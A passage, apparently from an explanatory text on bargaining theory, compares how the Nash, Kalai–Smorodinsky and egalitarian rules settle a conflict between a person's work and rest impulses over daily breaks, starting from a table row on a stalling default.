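| Stalling (0, 2) | 0% | 28% | 60% |

Under the Nash rule, the person now takes breaks every day from all three defaults. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule comes closer to the same answer, but stalling still affects its result. The egalitarian rule's result changes little, because the rule keeps adding full rest until the gains are equal, however much the work part gives up. A good compromise therefore makes the default matter much less under the Nash rule, but the choice of rule still matters. If the person already has the habit of resting every day, even the better breaks are worth less to the rest part than what it has now, so the habit stays under all three rules.
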